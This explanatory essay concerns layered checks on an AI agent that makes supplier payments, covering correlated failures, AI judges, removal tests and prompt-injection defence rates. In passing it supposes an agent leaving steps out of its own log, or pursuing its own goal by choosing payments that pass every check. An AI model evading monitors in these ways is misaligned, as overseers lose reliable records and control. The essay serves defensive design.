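Software engineers encountered this problem long before AI agents. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same difficult parts of a task. A later team repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by five AI coding agents, using a total of 23 models, and also found substantial shared failures.

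### Four causes a company can separate

A company can't make every fraud easy to detect, but it can remove some of the causes that its own systems create.

The behaviour monitor, the provenance labels and the trace may all depend on a log that the agent's own software writes. If the agent leaves the step where it read the email out of that log, all three lose the evidence. The company can avoid this by giving the checks different sources. For example, the payment system can compare the account with the supplier file using only the request it received, and a gateway can record the trace.

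If the same model prepares a payment and then judges it, an email that misleads it the first time may mislead it again. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites research on many pairs of models, which found that the models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as judge favours models similar to itself. The safest remedy is a check that doesn't use a language model. If the company wants an AI judge, it should at least withhold the first model's explanation from the judge, because it might persuade the judge to make the same mistake.

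An administrator who can edit the supplier file, weaken the payment rules and delete log entries can defeat every check in a few minutes, as can anyone who steals that administrator's password. The company can assign these powers to different people and require two of them to approve a change to the rules. That doesn't help if one administrator controls both people's accounts, because that administrator could reset their passwords and approve the change as both of them.

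Two checks can both pass because of one false source. If a clerk believes a fraudulent email and enters the fraudster's bank account in the supplier file, a provenance check will trace the account details to a trusted record. After the first payment, the account will also match the behavioural baseline. The two checks then appear to confirm each other, although both rely on the same email. If the clerk also updated the supplier's phone number from that email, calling the number on file will reach the fraudster. The clerk should take the number from a source the email couldn't have affected, such as the signed contract.

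*Trust, Accountability and Control* (Furno and Loia, *Information*, 2026) combined authentication, behavioural evidence and control over what an agent may execute. Its experimental system remained vulnerable to dishonest reports from observers authorised to report on behaviour, and to privileged operations that took place outside the system.

In accounts payable, a clerk with a valid login could record a phone call that never happened, and an administrator could create a payment directly on the bank's website, where the agent's checks don't apply. More checks on the agent wouldn't solve either problem. The company could compare the clerk's entry with the phone records, and have the bank require two people to approve any payment, however it was created.

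### Removing one check at a time

To find out what a check adds, the company can remove it and see which payments get through from a test set of harmful and legitimate ones. It should run every check on every test payment, even after one check has refused the payment, to record what the later checks would have done. It can then count the results for any combination of checks.

Suppose the company does this with 1,000 fraudulent and 1,000 legitimate payments and gets these results:

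| Checks in use | Frauds missed | Legitimate payments refused |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 30 | 78 |
| All except the account lookup | 160 | 59 |
| All except the email filter | 32 | 59 |
| All except the AI judge | 33 | 59 |
| Only the account lookup and the behaviour monitor | 95 | 40 |

The account lookup is clearly valuable, because without it 130 more frauds per 1,000 get through. Removing only the email filter lets through two more frauds per 1,000 and prevents 19 wrong refusals per 1,000 payments. At 50,000 payments a year, that is 950 fewer wrong refusals, which saves $1,900 in clerk time at $2 each. If the company faces five attempted frauds a year of $40,000 each, the filter's extra catches are worth only about $400 a year.

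Removing both the filter and the AI judge lets 65 more frauds through, although removing either one alone appears to make no difference, because either can catch those frauds without the other. Removing one of two interchangeable treasury agents likewise appears to make no difference. The company should therefore also test removing checks in pairs. Here it could drop the filter and keep the judge.

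A check's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to what it adds to other checks. Yang added rules for cloud systems to the text-matching rules, which reduced their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three AI judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of harmful actions on its own, yet it caught a few that such groups had missed.

The results of such tests also depend on how the company counts a referral to a person. One of Yang's judges missed 1.4% of harmful actions when referrals counted as catches, but 9.8% when they counted as misses. This choice reversed five of Yang's conclusions. The company should count a held payment as caught only if a clerk will examine it, and include the clerk's mistakes in the test. It should also record which model answered each time. For one of Yang's judges, the provider used a different version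 from the one requested in 50 of 112 batches, usually with no other sign of the change.

The company should test the assembled system as well as estimating its performance from the results of individual checks. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, combined seven safeguards for a chat model. The combination refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with the 60% estimated from each safeguard's separate results, and it also let through more attacks than estimated. This may be because a safeguard that alters a request changes what later safeguards receive. The tests included harmless requests chosen to provoke wrong refusals, so the refusal rate for ordinary requests would probably be lower.

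Removal tests measure overlap on the chosen cases, but they don't show what happens when a shared component breaks. To find out, the company can disconnect the log, put a false account in a test copy of the supplier file, or use a test administrator's account to change the rules, and then count how many checks still work.

Showing that checks have a very low miss rate takes a large test. Even if the four checks stopped every fraud in the test, the company would need almost 1,900 fraudulent test payments to show with 95% confidence that they miss no more than 0.16% of frauds. In Yang's test, all five checks missed the same 2 of 560 harmful actions, or 1 in 280. Multiplying their separate miss rates, with referrals counted as misses, would predict that all five miss only about 1 in 26,000.

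### Do imperfect checks still help?

Defenders of layered security can reply that a check can be useful without being independent or reliable, because it still makes an attack harder and may reveal it sooner. Alotaibi and Ahmed make the related point that correlation between layers reduces the benefit of adding another but doesn't eliminate it. Yang's results for two judges support this. One missed 59 harmful actions, and the other caught 30 of those. An independent judge with the same miss rate would have caught about 53, but 30 is still a real improvement.

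Additional checks deter attackers less when each attempt takes little effort. In 2025, Anthropic tested defences for a browser agent on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Cyber Security 360's *Zero Trust alla prova degli AI agent* reports that attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the defences and 11.2% with all of them. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about nine attempts on average instead of four, and having to send five more emails would hardly deter someone hoping to get $40,000.

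The benefit is much larger if somebody reacts to the failed attempts. At these rates, an attacker who can try ten times has a 93% chance of at least one success without the defences and a 70% chance with them. If the company stops the attacker after the first blocked attempt, the chance with the defences stays at 11.2%. This requires a blocked attempt to produce an alert and somebody to act on it, but OpenAI's responders let the test run continue after the alert of 27 June.

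The argument about earlier detection also holds only under certain conditions. Suppose the company normally learns of a fraud when the supplier complains after 28 days, and it adds a nightly check that finds half of the frauds within a day. The average delay falls to 14.5 days. Detection may still come too late to recover the first payment, but it can prevent later ones. But if the nightly check relies on the same supplier file as the payment system, it won't find a fraudulent account already entered there, and the delay for those frauds stays at 28 days.

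An imperfect check is worth having if it catches something the others miss, somebody responds to it, and its wrong refusals do less harm than it prevents. A fifth check that uses the same log as the other four may catch nothing new. As Zabolotnii's test showed, no way of combining checks helps with a fault that none of them can detect.

### A permitted payment that nobody wanted

Suppose Maria asks the agent to pay all the invoices due this week. One is for machine parts that arrived broken. The plant manager told Maria this in person, and she intends to withhold payment until the supplier replaces the parts, but neither of them has written any of this down. The agent pays the invoice. Every check passes because the supplier is genuine, the account is correct, the amount matches and the agent has behaved normally. A complete trace would show only that the agent followed its instructions.

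The company's evidence can't show that this payment fails to serve Maria's purpose. Adding more AI judges wouldn't help, because they would read the same request and ledger. An agent pursuing its own goal could also choose payments that pass every check, and the records might look just as ordinary.

TechRadar's *AI security is not enough*, an opinion piece by a marketing director at the data-software vendor Denodo, describes the same problem with customer data. A bank may allow its customer-service, fraud and lending agents to read the same account records. Information appropriate for investigating fraud may be inappropriate for deciding whether to offer someone a product, but permission to read the records covers both uses. The piece proposes giving agents more information about purpose and policy, which would also suit Denodo's marketing. This could help if the company using the agents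 has already written down the relevant purpose.

Asking Maria is more reliable, provided the company asks about the right thing. Lecture slides from UT Austin's *Authorization you build* advise that an approval cover one exact effect in one exact state, and never a goal. By this standard, Maria's request to pay the week's invoices didn't approve the payment for the broken parts. If the agent had shown her that invoice, she could have stopped the payment. But asking her about all 200 payments a day would defeat much of the purpose of having an agent, and she might start approving them without reading them.

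The company can turn part of Maria's purpose into a rule, for example by requiring the warehouse to record that it has accepted the goods before the agent pays. This would stop the payment for the broken parts, but not the payment of a different invoice that Maria wanted to delay because the supplier had promised her a discount by phone. The company can also show Maria a random sample of completed payments each week and ask which ones she would have wanted. It could then estimate how often the agent follows the rules but not her intentions, although the money would already have been paid.
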